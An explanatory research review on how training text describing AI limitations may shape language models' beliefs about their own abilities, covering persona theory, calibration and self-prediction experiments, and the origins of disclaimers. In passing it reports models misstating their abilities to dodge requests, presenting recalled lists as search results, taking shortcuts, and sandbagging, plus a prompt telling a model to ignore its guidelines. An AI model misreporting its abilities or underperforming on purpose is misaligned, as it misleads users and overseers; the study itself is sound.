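# How training data describing AI limitations shapes models' beliefs about their own abilities

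## What does it mean for a model to have a belief about its own abilities?

A large language model is a computer program that learns to write by predicting text, most of which people wrote and put on the internet. Some of that text is about language models. A typical sentence is "Language models cannot count letters." *The Strawberry Problem* (Cosma, Ruseti and colleagues) states that language models "consistently fail at simple character-level tasks, such as counting letters in words". A 2025 post on the linguistics blog Language Log makes a broader claim in its title, *AI systems still can't count*. Researchers use the term "AI discourse" for writing in the training data that describes AI systems, including what they can and cannot do.

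The hypothesis is that a model may apply text about AI limitations to itself. For example, a model that learns that language models cannot count letters, and that it is a language model, may conclude that it cannot count letters, whether or not that is true. It might then give the user a disclaimer, make little effort, or miscount.

*LLMs don't know who they are* (Variengien, 2026) suggests that a model's picture of itself may come more from pretraining text about older models than from anything the model has done. When asked which model they were, with no other instructions, the newest Claude and OpenAI models could name their family but not their version. They also misjudged their strength. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest public models, and Haiku 5.5, from Anthropic's smallest tier, gave themselves similar scores on a general index of AI capability. Variengien describes these as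 quick experiments, and they do not test the conjecture about pretraining text.

A better-known, related hypothesis concerns motives. *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI* argues that a model that learns to predict blog posts about powerful AIs with bad goals becomes more likely to adopt bad goals. The idea is harder to believe for skills in one respect, because a model can act on a goal as soon as it adopts one, but a model that can count presumably doesn't lose that skill by training on text claiming it can't. If such text lowers a model's test score, it probably does so by changing how the model uses a skill it still has.

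### Pretraining, post-training and persona

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model predicts the next piece of a text, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the right piece slightly more likely next time. This happens trillions of times. Predicting well requires knowing facts and recognizing who is speaking, since a physicist and a poet will finish the same sentence differently. The resulting "base model" can therefore play different characters by predicting what each might say, as *The Assistant Axis* (2026) puts it.

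None of those characters yet represents the model itself. If a base model completes "Language models cannot" with "count letters", it has made a good guess about how a document continues, but it has not expressed a belief about its own abilities.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. It may include further training on selected conversations, reinforcement learning (which makes the model more likely to produce answers that score well), and training to match a written description of how the assistant should behave. Anthropic says it pretrained Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, on large and varied datasets, then used "substantial post-training" to make it an effective assistant.

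Post-training produces a persona, the character a model speaks as. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the hidden characteristics that persist across one speaker's documents, such as traits, values and style. Someone who writes formally at work and casually to friends can still have one persona. A low opinion of one's own arithmetic could plausibly be one of these characteristics.

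*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that pretraining teaches a model many characters and that post-training draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant. If so, what the model expects the Assistant to be good at depends partly on what kind of character it takes the Assistant to be, which the many descriptions of AI assistants in its training data could influence. A novelist who can add will still write wrong sums for a character who can't. A model might similarly give wrong answers because it expects the Assistant to get them wrong, so its accuracy would fall even though its ability was intact. This is an extrapolation from the persona selection model, which is itself more a way of organising evidence than a settled theory.

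Internet training data also includes both favorable and critical descriptions of AI's abilities. *A natural language interface for everyday life* (Zhang, Blodgett and Markl, 2026) examines the marketing of four large AI companies, including OpenAI's promise that GPT-5 "puts expert-level intelligence in everyone's hands". It also describes a large critical literature which holds that these products are much weaker than their makers claim. One criticism, that language models only parrot statistical patterns, was common enough by 2023 that *Large Language Models* (van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues, 2023) singled it out for assessment. According to *Breaking the Illusion of Identity in LLM Tooling* (2026), the tone of the prompt determines whether a model describes itself in the language of the marketing or of the criticism. So there is no reason to assume in advance that the net effect of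 all this text is to make models modest about their abilities.

### Belief as a pattern in behavior

"Belief" here has a functional sense and means a stable pattern in what a model says and does. A model believes that it cannot count letters if attributing that belief to it helps an observer predict many different things about it, such as how it answers a direct question, whether it accepts a counting task, whether it uses a tool, and what odds it would take on its own success. This implies nothing about experience. Philosophers disagree about whether language models really believe anything, but the hypothesis doesn't depend on the answer. The philosopher David Chalmers uses the term "quasi-belief" for much the same purpose, and *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025) stresses that the term is a stipulation, which leaves open whether the model really has beliefs.

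A definition like this is only useful if a model can fail to meet it. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, built a test that a model can fail. They took 500 cases in each of three settings: whether a patient should have a test for kidney disease, whether a given player in a game of Werewolf is the werewolf, and which way a social science experiment came out. For every case they put 16 different questions to the model. Some asked for a probability, some for a decision, and some offered a bet. They then supposed that a single hidden number z, between 0 and 1, stood behind all the answers to a case as the model's degree of belief. For a yes-or-no decision a, the assumed link was

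logit Pr(a = 1 | z) = α + β · logit(z),

where logit(p) is the logarithm of the odds p/(1 − p), α sets how readily the model says yes to that question, and β sets how sharply its choice depends on z. For questions that asked for a probability, they assumed that the stated number scatters around z itself.

The test was to hide some of the answers, estimate z from the rest, and predict the hidden ones. This would not work if a model's answers had no common source. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked cases correctly about 80 to 95% of the time, where chance would give 50%, and accounted for roughly 60 to 90% of the variation in the answers. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models. Smolin and Wilder also found that asking a capable model for a probability measures z fairly well, which is encouraging for studying self-assessment (a model's estimate, in words or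 in choices, of whether it can do a task) by asking.

The beliefs in that study were about patients, players and experiments, so it does not establish that models hold equally coherent beliefs about themselves. The same method would work for those beliefs, with "I will get this problem right" in place of "this patient has kidney disease". The study also found that a model's belief about a case can shift as it reasons. A model's judgment at the start of an attempt may therefore change during the attempt, which matters for the 2026 research problems that models first called hopeless.

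Anthropic's *Won't vs. Can't* shows that a model's statement about its ability may not express a belief. Claude 3 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model, can draw simple pictures out of text characters. When asked whether it was "physically" able to draw a cat this way, it said yes and drew one. When asked the same about a bomb, it said it had no ability to draw with text characters at all. Anthropic tried other pairs of pleasant and unpleasant subjects, and in about three quarters of all the pairs the model claimed the ability only for the pleasant one. It never claimed the ability only for the unpleasant one. Someone who believed the model's denial would have wrongly predicted that it couldn't draw the cat. The subject of the picture predicts the model's answer better than any fixed belief it has about its drawing ability.

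### What a model says, whether it tries, and how well it does

The hypothesis could be true in several ways. Training text that describes AI limitations might change what a model says about its ability, whether it tries a task and how long it keeps going, or how accurate it is when it does try. Evidence for one of these effects is not evidence for the others.

What a model says it knows can differ from what it knows. Imagine a model that answers 80 of 100 factual questions correctly but, when asked beforehand, claims to know only 40 of the answers. A user who only asked "do you know this?" would miss half of the correct answers the model would have given if asked the questions directly. A benchmark has to collect both claims and answers to measure this gap, and *LLMs Don’t Know What They Know* (2026) has one task that asks for a value alone and another that asks for a value and a claim.

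Latent capability is what a model can do with the best prompting, tools, effort and light further training. Elicited performance is what it does in a given test. For example, drawing in text characters was within Claude 3 Sonnet's latent capability, but its elicited performance would have been near zero on a test that asked only for drawings of bombs.

Suppose a model could solve 80 of 100 problems if it tried them all, but it declines 30, chosen without regard to difficulty. It will solve about 56 (0.7 × 0.8 × 100). The final score alone doesn't distinguish this model from one that tried all 100 and solved 56, yet the first could improve by attempting more problems, while the second would have to get better at solving them. A gap between latent capability and elicited performance can also have causes unrelated to belief, such as a clumsy prompt, a limit on answer length, or sandbagging (strategic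 underperformance).

### From a sentence to a score

A sentence on a web page can lower a model's score only if several things happen in sequence, and showing that each one happened requires a different kind of evidence.

Repeating a claim is weak evidence that a model believes it, because a model can know that people write "language models cannot count letters" without treating it as true. Stronger evidence is that the model endorses the claim in unfamiliar formats and draws conclusions from it. *Social Priors* (2026) provides an example using synthetic document finetuning, which is further training on generated documents that all assert some claim. The documents gave different accounts of what users of AI assistants intend, and one model, OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct, endorsed the account it was trained on in 240 of 240 responses. Training on documents that described users as kind also led models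 to rate the world in general as better and safer, and a probe of the models' internal activity showed that they represented the trained claims as more true than the rival ones. These results concern beliefs about users. They make it likely that models would adopt claims about AI skills just as easily, but the experiments did not test this.

**The model applies the text to itself.** Pretraining on text about AI may not be enough to make this happen. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) measured how likely a model was to complete "As an AI language model, I don't have ..." with a denial of inner experience. Although the phrase was in the pretraining data, the probability of that completion was still near zero after four trillion tokens (word fragments) of pretraining. The base model could write lines for such a chatbot when a story called for one, but it didn't make the denial by default. Supervised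 fine-tuning, the stage of post-training that uses example conversations, then multiplied the probability by about 200 with only 0.65 billion tokens. If disclaimers about skills work the same way, a model's "I can't count" may come more from its example conversations than from text about language models. The paper also describes the denial as closer to a policy than to a belief.

*Story Imprinting* (2026), however, trained models on third-person stories about human characters. The Assistant took on habits from characters that resembled it, such as bringing up crows on a certain cue, even though the stories contained no direct information about the Assistant. If models can pick up habits from fictional humans, it would be odd if they picked up nothing from text that is explicitly about AI. But a habit is easy to copy, and it's less clear what copying an incapacity would mean. A cleaner test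 would be to train one model on "language models cannot do X" and a second on "this other machine cannot do X", then check whether only the first changes what it says about itself.

Measuring a shift in self-assessment requires the model's estimates of its own success on the same tasks before and after training, along with its actual success rate both times. Without the success rates, a lower estimate might be accurate because training made the model worse at the tasks. The closest experiment on trained beliefs about the self, *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026), does not measure a skill corresponding to the trained belief.

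If a model has a belief about its own abilities, its effort or answers should shift with that belief. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan et al., 2025) found that models' decisions are approximately rational given their own estimates of success. The models were too optimistic and chose badly as a result. By the same logic, a model that is too pessimistic should turn down work it could do, although the study did not test this by lowering the models' estimates.

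A more direct hint comes from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Fortune (2025) reported that the software company Cognition had found the model underestimating how much more text it could produce and taking shortcuts as it approached the supposed limit. Cognition switched on a mode with room for a million tokens but still capped use at 200,000. The shortcuts stopped because the model now estimated that it had plenty of room. This is close to the ideal test, since the estimate changed and the model's skill presumably did not. But it's one company's account, and the model was estimating its remaining space rather than its skill.

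No published study appears to have trained a model on claims that AI is weak at a skill and then measured that skill. The case that such training affects performance therefore has to combine experiments on separate steps of the process, and many of those experiments are about something other than ability.

### True, outdated and always-false statements

Some discouraging statements about models' abilities are true, and a model that learns them should judge itself more accurately. Anthropic's post also gives an example of this. When asked to search the code-hosting site GitHub, Claude 3.5 Haiku, running without internet access, would sometimes list repositories from memory. If it had better understood that it could not search, it would not have given the user a list that only looked like search results.

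Other claims about AI limitations were once true but are now out of date. On September 1, 2024, Liang (2024) explained a well-known failure in *Why ChatGPT Can't Count How Many Rs in Strawberry*. Less than two weeks later, Liang added a note that OpenAI's new o1 models could do it, but the title stayed the same. Claims about poor vision may be going out of date too. In June 2026, Understanding AI's *Anthropic has caught up to OpenAI in image understanding* reported that "until recently" leading models had struggled to read an analog clock or count the items in a picture. Claims about harder tasks can also go out of date quickly. In *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops*, von Hippel (2026) describes giving AI companies a theoretical physics calculation that seemed out of reach and seeing Claude complete it a month later.

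Outdated statements are probably the most important kind, because pretraining guarantees that a model will see them. Pretraining text is written before the model exists, so anything it reports about the performance of language models describes earlier ones. When abilities are rising quickly, those reports will tend to be too low for the new model.

A few statements were never true of any model. *Why AI Can't Count the R's in Strawberry* claims that the design of language models permanently prevents them from counting letters, however strong they get at other tasks. Counting letters is hard for models because they receive words in chunks of several letters and don't see the spelling directly, but it isn't impossible. Cosma and colleagues, whose abstract also contains the discouraging sentence quoted earlier, trained models that receive text in such chunks on 19 artificial tasks and found that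 the ability to reason about characters emerges suddenly and late in training.

A statement can make a model underrate itself in the way the hypothesis describes only if it is outdated, was always false, or is true but the model reads it too broadly. For example, a commenter under the Language Log post objected that the trouble was with counting letters, and much less with counting in general. A model that learned the post's title but not the comment might come to doubt its ability to count anything. The same statement can also be true of one model and false of its successor, or true of a model working unaided and false once it can run code. So nobody can tell whether a statement misleads a given model without measuring what the model can do and comparing that with what it says it can do.

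## Do models overrate or underrate what they can do?

The hypothesis predicts that text about AI limitations makes models expect to fail at tasks they can do. In most measurements, however, language models overestimate how often they will succeed. A few recent measurements have found models underrating their own work, but text about AI is only one possible explanation.

### Calibration and discrimination

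Suppose a model states an 80% chance of solving each of 100 tasks and then solves 55. Calibration is the agreement between stated chances of success and the actual rate of success, so this model is badly calibrated. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, use two measures of the error. Overconfidence is the average stated chance minus the success rate:

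overconfidence = (1/N) Σ p̂ᵢ − (1/N) Σ yᵢ,

where N is the number of tasks, p̂ᵢ is the stated chance on task i, and yᵢ is 1 if the model solved the task and 0 if it didn't. In the example this is 0.80 − 0.55 = 0.25, or 25 percentage points. A negative number means underconfidence.

Overconfidence on some tasks can cancel out underconfidence on others. Expected calibration error (ECE) avoids this by sorting the tasks into bins according to the stated chance and averaging the size of the gap in each bin:

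ECE = Σₘ (nₘ/N) · |accₘ − confₘ|,

where bin m holds nₘ tasks, with success rate accₘ and average stated chance confₘ. The example has only one bin, so its ECE is also 0.25.

Discrimination is the ability to give higher chances to tasks one will succeed at than to tasks one will fail. Researchers usually measure it with a number called AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success had a higher stated chance than a randomly chosen failure, counting ties as half:

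AUROC = Pr(p̂ of success > p̂ of failure) + ½ · Pr(p̂ of success = p̂ of failure).

Perfect ranking scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. A model that always gives 80% as its confidence scores 0.5, because every comparison is a tie. It would also score 0.5 if it always gave 55%, its actual accuracy, even though it would then be perfectly calibrated.

Another model could solve the same 55 tasks but assign a 90% chance of success to each of them and 70% to each of the 45 it fails. Its average estimate would be 81%, making it overconfident by 26 points, and its ECE would be 0.37, worse than before. But its AUROC would be 1. Anyone who knew its record could give it only the tasks it rates above 80%, and it would solve all of them.

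*EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) had eight models judge their own progress on tasks in a physical or simulated environment. The models were generally overconfident in these judgments, but all eight tended to be more confident when they were right than when they were wrong (AUROC from 0.53 to 0.93, where 0.5 is chance). *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) similarly concludes that an agent's stated confidence is useful for ranking, but works as a probability only after it is calibrated against real results.

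If discouraging text lowered all of a model's estimates equally, it would change the model's calibration but not its ranking of tasks. If it lowered only the estimates for skills that people often say AI lacks, it would also make the ranking worse, because the model would rate tasks it can do in those areas below tasks it can't do elsewhere.

### Three experiments on predicting success

In much research on confidence, models rate how sure they are of an answer they have already given. The estimate a model makes before starting is more relevant to the hypothesis, because it could stop the model from trying. Kadavath and colleagues began this line of work in 2022 by testing whether models could predict which questions they would answer correctly. In December 2025, Barkan, Black and Sourbut extended it to programming with three experiments.

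In the first experiment, researchers asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short Python tasks from the BigCodeBench benchmark in one attempt. They warned the models that predicting success and then failing would be "a very costly mistake". The models then attempted the tasks separately. The researchers turned off step-by-step reasoning, because a model could otherwise have solved the task before predicting the result. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most were better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve. Among Claude models, overconfidence fell steadily as general ability rose. Llama and GPT models showed no such trend.

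The next experiment penalized failure. A model was offered nine work contracts in a row, each for one Python task. It could decline, or accept and gain $1 for correct code or lose $1 for incorrect code. The researchers ran 512 such sequences, chosen so that the model could do half of the tasks. Accepting every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, the same as declining every contract, while accepting only the tasks it could do would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered. The model could see earlier contracts and their results, and its instructions stated that accepting a contract and failing showed it had been overconfident.

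GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates and kept earning about zero. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half the time, and its profits rose. It declined more often but had not become better at telling the tasks it could do from the ones it couldn't. Its stated chances of success fell much less than its acceptance rate, and several other large models showed the same pattern. All the models still predicted success more than half the time, though they had failed half the tasks.

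This experiment resembles a small-scale test of the hypothesis, except that the evidence of weakness was in the prompt instead of the training data. Some models largely ignored that evidence, while others rated themselves slightly lower but became much less willing to try. They may partly have been following instructions, which also told models to decline any contract they weren't confident about.

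The last experiment used 499 longer tasks from SWE-Bench Verified, which asks a model to fix real problems in software projects. Ten models, five from OpenAI and five from Anthropic, could make up to 70 tool calls per task, for example to run a command. After each call, they estimated their chance of eventually succeeding. The researchers expected these estimates to improve as the models learned more about the task, but for most models they didn't. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident on average as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. The Sonnet models quickly gained confidence on tasks they went on to solve, so at first their estimates got better at ranking the tasks by likely success. They then slowly gained confidence on tasks they would fail, which made the ranking worse than at the start. Reasoning models did no better than the others.

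### From an estimate to a decision

A simple rule connects a model's estimate to what it should do. If success gains R and failure costs C, attempting a task is worthwhile when

p̂ · R − (1 − p̂) · C > 0, or equivalently p̂ > C / (R + C).

When success earns $1 and failure costs $1, a task is worth accepting if the chance of success is above 50%. The model that states 80% on every task therefore accepts them all. If 80% were accurate, it would earn an average of 0.80 − 0.20 = $0.60 per task. It solves only 55%, so it earns 0.55 − 0.45 = $0.10. If failure cost $3, the threshold would rise to 75% and the model would still accept every task. It would then lose an average of $0.80 per task, although its stated confidence implies a gain of $0.20.

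An underconfident model makes the opposite mistake. If it could solve 80% of the tasks but puts its success rate at 40%, it declines them all and gives up an average of 60 cents on each. This mistake may be harder to correct than overconfidence, because a model in the contract experiment got feedback only on tasks it accepted. An overconfident model saw its failures, while a model that declined everything would have received no evidence that its estimate was too low.

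The rule also applies to deciding whether a task is worth the effort. Suppose solving a research problem is worth 100 units and a serious attempt takes effort worth 10, whether or not it succeeds. The attempt is worthwhile if the chance of success is above 10%. A model with a true chance of 30% that estimates its chance at 2% will not try, and gives up an expected gain of 20. A model with the same true chance that estimates 90% is much further off, but it makes the right choice by trying.

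Barkan and colleagues checked whether models follow a rule of this kind. They grouped the contract decisions by how much money the model had at the time, then found the stated chance that best separated accepted contracts from declined ones in each group. These thresholds correctly sorted nearly all the decisions. The researchers then worked out how much each model seemed to value money. If u(w) is the value of having w dollars, a model at its threshold p is indifferent between accepting and declining, so

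p · u(w + 1) + (1 − p) · u(w − 1) = u(w).

For example, suppose a model has no money and a threshold of 70%. Setting u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1 gives u(−1) = −0.7/0.3, or about −2.3, so losing a dollar counts for more than twice as much as gaining one. All the models preferred more money to less and were averse to risk. Risk aversion helps explain why Sonnet 3.5's acceptance rate fell so far. A model with a 70% threshold switches from accepting to refusing when its estimate drops from 75% to 65%.

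The match between estimates and choices is a correlation. A model might reach a decision some other way and then write down a number that fits it. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports evidence from multiple-choice experiments that the link is causal.

In a 2025 companion post, *Do LLMs know what they're capable of?*, Barkan and colleagues measured how much profit GPT-4.1 lost to poor calibration and how much to poor discrimination. They applied the 50% rule to its estimates from the single-task experiment, after weighting the tasks so that it would solve half of them. The estimates were so high that following the rule meant accepting every contract, which earned nothing. Choosing the best threshold based on the model's actual results raised the profit to about 10 cents per contract, far below the maximum of 50 cents. Correcting GPT-4.1's overconfidence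 would therefore help somewhat, but its larger problem was that it couldn't tell which tasks it would fail.

### Overconfidence in newer models

Tests of newer models and longer tasks have mostly given the same result. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 100 difficult software repairs. Before each repair, a separate copy of the model read the project and estimated the chance of success. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) asked for similar estimates on tasks that a model carries out by typing commands into a terminal. Its set of 100 terminal tasks is the easier of its two task sets.

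| Model | Task | Average stated chance | Success rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | Software repairs | 70% | 35% | Kaddour and colleagues |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Software repairs | 99% | 22% | Kaddour and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Software repairs | 64% | 27% | Kaddour and colleagues |
| GLM-5.2 | Terminal tasks | about 86% | 73% | Suvarna and colleagues |
| Tmax-9B | Terminal tasks | about 77% | 55% | Suvarna and colleagues |
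| Qwen3.5-9B | Terminal tasks | about 80% | 42% | Suvarna and colleagues |

On the terminal tasks, the average stated chances of success differ by about 9 points, while the actual success rates differ by 31 points. On one task, GLM-5.2, a leading open model, and Qwen3.5-9B, which is small enough to run on a consumer device, both put their chance of success at 88%. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of its 32 attempts, and Qwen3.5-9B failed all 32 of its own. Both estimates may have reflected how routine the task looked rather than each model's ability.

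Models also remain highly confident after they have done the work. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated a confidence of 90% or more for nearly all its answers. In one condition, its confidence in these answers averaged 98.5%, but only 83% of them were correct. Anthropic's Fable 5 varied more in its stated confidence. None of the models declined to answer any question.

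### Why might discouraging text leave models overconfident?

These results count against the broad version of the hypothesis, in which training on text about AI's failures makes a model generally pessimistic, but the text could still lower a model's estimates of its abilities. Suppose a model solves 55% of its tasks and would have predicted 90% if it had never been trained on criticism of AI. If the criticism lowers its prediction to 80%, the prediction becomes more accurate. The harm the hypothesis describes occurs only if the model ends up underestimating its ability on some task.

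Companies' marketing is also in the training data and could raise models' estimates of their own abilities. Michael and colleagues suggest that post-training on human preferences could add to overconfidence if people prefer assistants that sound sure of themselves. The many solved problems in training data could also raise these estimates, because a model may mistake having seen a solution for being able to produce one.

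Kale, in *Mirage of Mastery* (2026), tested whether models' confidence comes from memorized solutions. Four models each invented problems in science, technology, engineering and medicine that they were confident they could solve. Kale replaced technical terms with others from the same field, translated the instructions from English into German, French or Spanish, and changed the numbers by about 15%. The models could then either answer the altered problems or say that they were beyond them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rejected 46% of them, Mistral Large 58%, and GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 79%. Kale concludes that the original confidence came from memorized material.

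The models may have overrated themselves on the original problems, but they may instead have underrated themselves on the altered ones, which experts had checked were still feasible. To tell which, researchers would have to make the models attempt the problems they rejected. Either way, the models' judgments changed with wording that should have barely affected the difficulty.

Whether models overrate or underrate themselves also depends on how hard the test is. Michael and colleagues gave 11 models six sets of questions and found average confidence of 88% against accuracy of 79%. But the models were overconfident on hard sets and underconfident on easy ones, as people tend to be. To vary difficulty alone, the researchers asked models to guess a person's age at death and state the chance that the guess was within a certain number of years. With a margin of one year, the models' average stated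 chance was 34%, while the true chance was about 10%. With a margin of 20 years, they stated 81% on average, and the true chance was 92%.

Confidence fell as tasks got harder, but not by enough. Any estimate that responds too weakly to difficulty will be too high on hard tasks and too low on easy ones, so this "hard-easy effect" needs no special cause. Researchers usually prefer benchmarks that models often fail, because easy ones don't distinguish between models. Some of the reported overconfidence therefore comes from the choice of test.

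The hard-easy effect also makes evidence for the hypothesis harder to interpret. Outdated claims about AI mostly concern tasks that were once hard for models and have become easy, such as counting letters. A model might underrate itself on such a task because of those claims, or because it underrates itself on every easy task. A fair comparison would use two skills the model is equally good at, one that people often say AI lacks and one that they don't.

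Based on the hard-easy effect alone, models should be too optimistic about research-level problems that have defeated experts. In several cases in 2026, however, a model called such a problem hopeless and then made progress on it, so something else must have lowered its estimate. That could be text about AI, but it could also be text about the problem, since writing about a famous open question often describes failed attempts to answer it. The benchmarks above contain no open research problems, so their findings of overconfidence may not apply there.

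A model's stated confidence can also depend on when it is asked. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) asked three older models for their confidence either along with their answers or beforehand, as a prediction of how many of ten questions they would get right. For GPT-4o on expert-level chemistry, asking beforehand cut the expected calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) from 48.5 to 16.1 points. On easy subjects, models could end up underconfident. The difference may arise because giving an answer commits a model to it. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found the pattern in its title in reasoning models as well. The 2025 paper also found that the models' confidence changed when they played an expert or a layperson, though their accuracy stayed about the same.

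Asking models to estimate their performance before they start a task reduces their overconfidence, but they usually remain overconfident. Barkan and colleagues asked beforehand and found that every model was overconfident. The models in the table also gave their estimates beforehand. This timing matters because, if confidence rises after a model commits to an answer, asking only afterwards could hide earlier pessimism.

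A more promising explanation is that people write about AI limitations in terms of general skills, as in "Language models cannot do arithmetic", while benchmarks contain specific tasks. A task may never mention the skill it tests and may look like many solved problems in the training data. A model could therefore give a low estimate of its arithmetic ability in general and still be confident about a particular sum. None of the experiments above checked this. An easy test would be to ask a model what share of letter-counting questions it would get right, then ask for its chance of getting each of 100 such questions right, and compare both estimates with its score. If only the general estimate is too low, text about AI limitations may affect what models say about themselves more than what they attempt.

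### Recent cases of underestimation

The clearest recent case is *Your Agents Are Not Time Aware*, an August 2026 post about how well coding agents judge their own running time. The agents rebuilt existing programs without seeing the original code, then estimated their scores without seeing the test results. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated themselves by about 20 points on average. In a later round with newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol overrated itself by 7 points, but Claude Opus 5 underrated itself by 11 to 15. It gave itself 86% on two runs that had scored 99.5% and 96.7%.

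Opus 5 averaged 96.8% on these tasks, so it could overestimate its scores by at most about 3 points on average, and any caution in its estimates would appear as underconfidence. On one program where both newer models scored badly, each estimated around 70%, but the actual scores were 7% and 14.5%. Opus 5 therefore underestimated its good work and greatly overestimated its bad work, as the hard-easy effect would predict.

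How the question was asked may also have contributed. The older models were told to rate themselves at the end of the task instruction, while the newer ones received a separate question afterwards. A commenter suggested that this later question, "How well did you do?", might imply that something was wrong. That can't be the whole explanation, because Sol received the same question and still overrated itself.

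Opus 5 may also have learned from research on its predecessors. Barkan and colleagues predicted in their companion post that future training data would include findings that language models are overconfident, and that this might help later models correct themselves. Those findings are also AI discourse, and a model that gave them too much weight could underrate its work. The steady decline in overconfidence among earlier Claude models is consistent with this explanation, but also with ordinary improvements in training.

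Kaddour and colleagues found a different kind of underestimation in the middle of tasks. They showed a copy of the model the work done so far and asked for the chance of success. For Claude Opus 4.5, the average estimate was 58% a quarter of the way through, 37% at the halfway point and 17% at three quarters, then rose to 61% once the work was finished. The true success rate was 27%. The mid-task drop was almost no help in predicting success, because estimates fell about as much on tasks that succeeded as on tasks that failed. An agent that used these estimates to decide when to stop would be nearly as likely to abandon a good attempt as a bad one.

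Barkan and colleagues saw the reverse of this decline in Claude Sonnet models, whose confidence grew as they worked. The two studies used different models and tasks, but they also differed in who judged the work. The Sonnet models estimated the outcome of work they were still doing, whereas Kaddour and colleagues used a separate copy of the model, with instructions to look for signs of confusion. Half-finished work probably looks worse to a model searching for problems than to the model doing it.

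The post on running time also found that agents underrate their speed. Across 235 tasks, Fable 5 predicted about three times as much time as it needed, and GPT-5.6 Sol about seven times as much. Sol often stopped after half an hour regardless of the task, which could have made its predictions look too long. But even in runs that scored at least 95%, it overestimated the time almost tenfold.

A separate test changed only who was supposed to do the task. Both models expected a human expert to take three to four times as long as they would, so they weren't simply repeating human timings. They expected "a frontier AI agent" to take slightly longer than themselves, and their estimates for both were too long. A model that had learned about AI's speed from accounts of older systems would give answers like these, but the test did not show where the estimates came from.

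## Where do a model's statements about its limits come from?

When a model writes "I can't count letters", the sentence could have at least three origins. The model may have learned a description of AI systems from pretraining text and applied it to itself. It may be repeating a line from the example conversations that developers use in post-training. Or it may have some access to its own internal states and be reporting on them. If the statement comes from pretraining text, a base model should already tend to produce it. If it comes from example conversations, it should appear suddenly during fine-tuning. If it is based on internal states, it should differ between models that differ in ability.

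### One disclaimer, followed through training

Kristina Šekrst's *Who Put the I in AI?* traced the disclaimer "As an AI language model, I don't have ..." from the training text to the finished assistant. The study used two families of small models whose developers published checkpoints, which are copies saved at many points in training. Pythia was trained on the Pile, a corpus that predates the spread of chatbots. OLMo 2 was trained on four trillion tokens of newer text that includes chatbot transcripts, and its developers also released a checkpoint after each main stage of post-training.

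Šekrst gave 66 pretraining checkpoints of OLMo 2 the opening of the disclaimer and compared the probabilities of six next words: "feelings", "emotions", "opinions", "access", "hands" and "data". The probability of "feelings" stayed flat during pretraining, although Šekrst had expected the model to pick the word up gradually from the chatbot transcripts. At the end of pretraining, "feelings" had 0.13% of the probability shared among the six words, and "access" had 96%. After supervised fine-tuning on example conversations, "feelings" had risen roughly 200-fold to 25%, and "access" had fallen to 24%.

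Šekrst also counted phrases in the training text for each stage. The table gives occurrences per billion tokens. Dolma stands in for OLMo 2's pretraining text, which is similar but not identical. The preference data consists of pairs of answers, one marked as better, and the counts include both answers.

| Phrase | The Pile | Dolma | Example conversations | Preference data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
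| "as an AI language model" | 0 | 0.28 | 2,664 | 4,907 |
| "I don't have feelings" | 2.4 | 2.9 | 175 | 203 |
| "I don't have access" | 72 | 100 | 729 | 1,489 |
| "I don't have time" | 226 | 366 | 106 | 165 |

In ordinary writing, people mention lacking access more than 30 times as often as lacking feelings. The base model therefore completed the disclaimer as a person would complete "I don't have". The phrase "as an AI language model" appears 742 times in Dolma's 2.6 trillion tokens and 1,737 times in the example conversations, a dataset about 4,000 times smaller. The timing and the counts both point to post-training as the source of this disclaimer.

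The disclaimers also depended on the chat format, the hidden markers that show a model whose turn it is to speak. The finished OLMo 2 assistant referred to itself as an AI in 34% of its responses to a set of questions and story openings with the markers, and in 5% without them. Its answers also depended on the wording of the prompt. When asked "Are you conscious?", the assistant said no in 23 of 25 answers, but when told to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly, it said yes in 19 of 25. Researchers could test a disclaimer about skill in the same way. If a model stops claiming that it can't do arithmetic when the chat format is removed, or when someone tells it to ignore its guidelines, the claim is probably a habit of the Assistant persona and is weak evidence of how well the model does arithmetic.

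There are several reasons not to apply these results directly to beliefs about ability. The models had between 0.4 and 1.4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), far fewer than current leading assistants. The disclaimer is a denial of experience, not of skill. Šekrst also counted first-person formulas, not sentences such as "language models cannot count", which could be very common even in a corpus with few of those formulas. Newer corpora probably also contain more chatbot text than Dolma does.

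OLMo 2 learned something about AI from pretraining. Its base model mentioned AI systems in the third person in 29% of its continuations, and 74% of its first-person statements as an AI came when the prompt was a story about a chatbot. Fine-tuning could therefore teach a model to speak as an AI, while much of what the model believes an AI can do could come from pretraining text, which is consistent with the persona selection model.

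### Disclaimers about skills

"I don't have access" is the phrase in the table that comes closest to a statement about ability. It is about seven times as common in the example conversations as in Dolma. But access depends on what a model is connected to, and a model without internet access is right to say it can't open a web page. People also write the phrase about themselves, so the count isn't limited to statements by or about AI.

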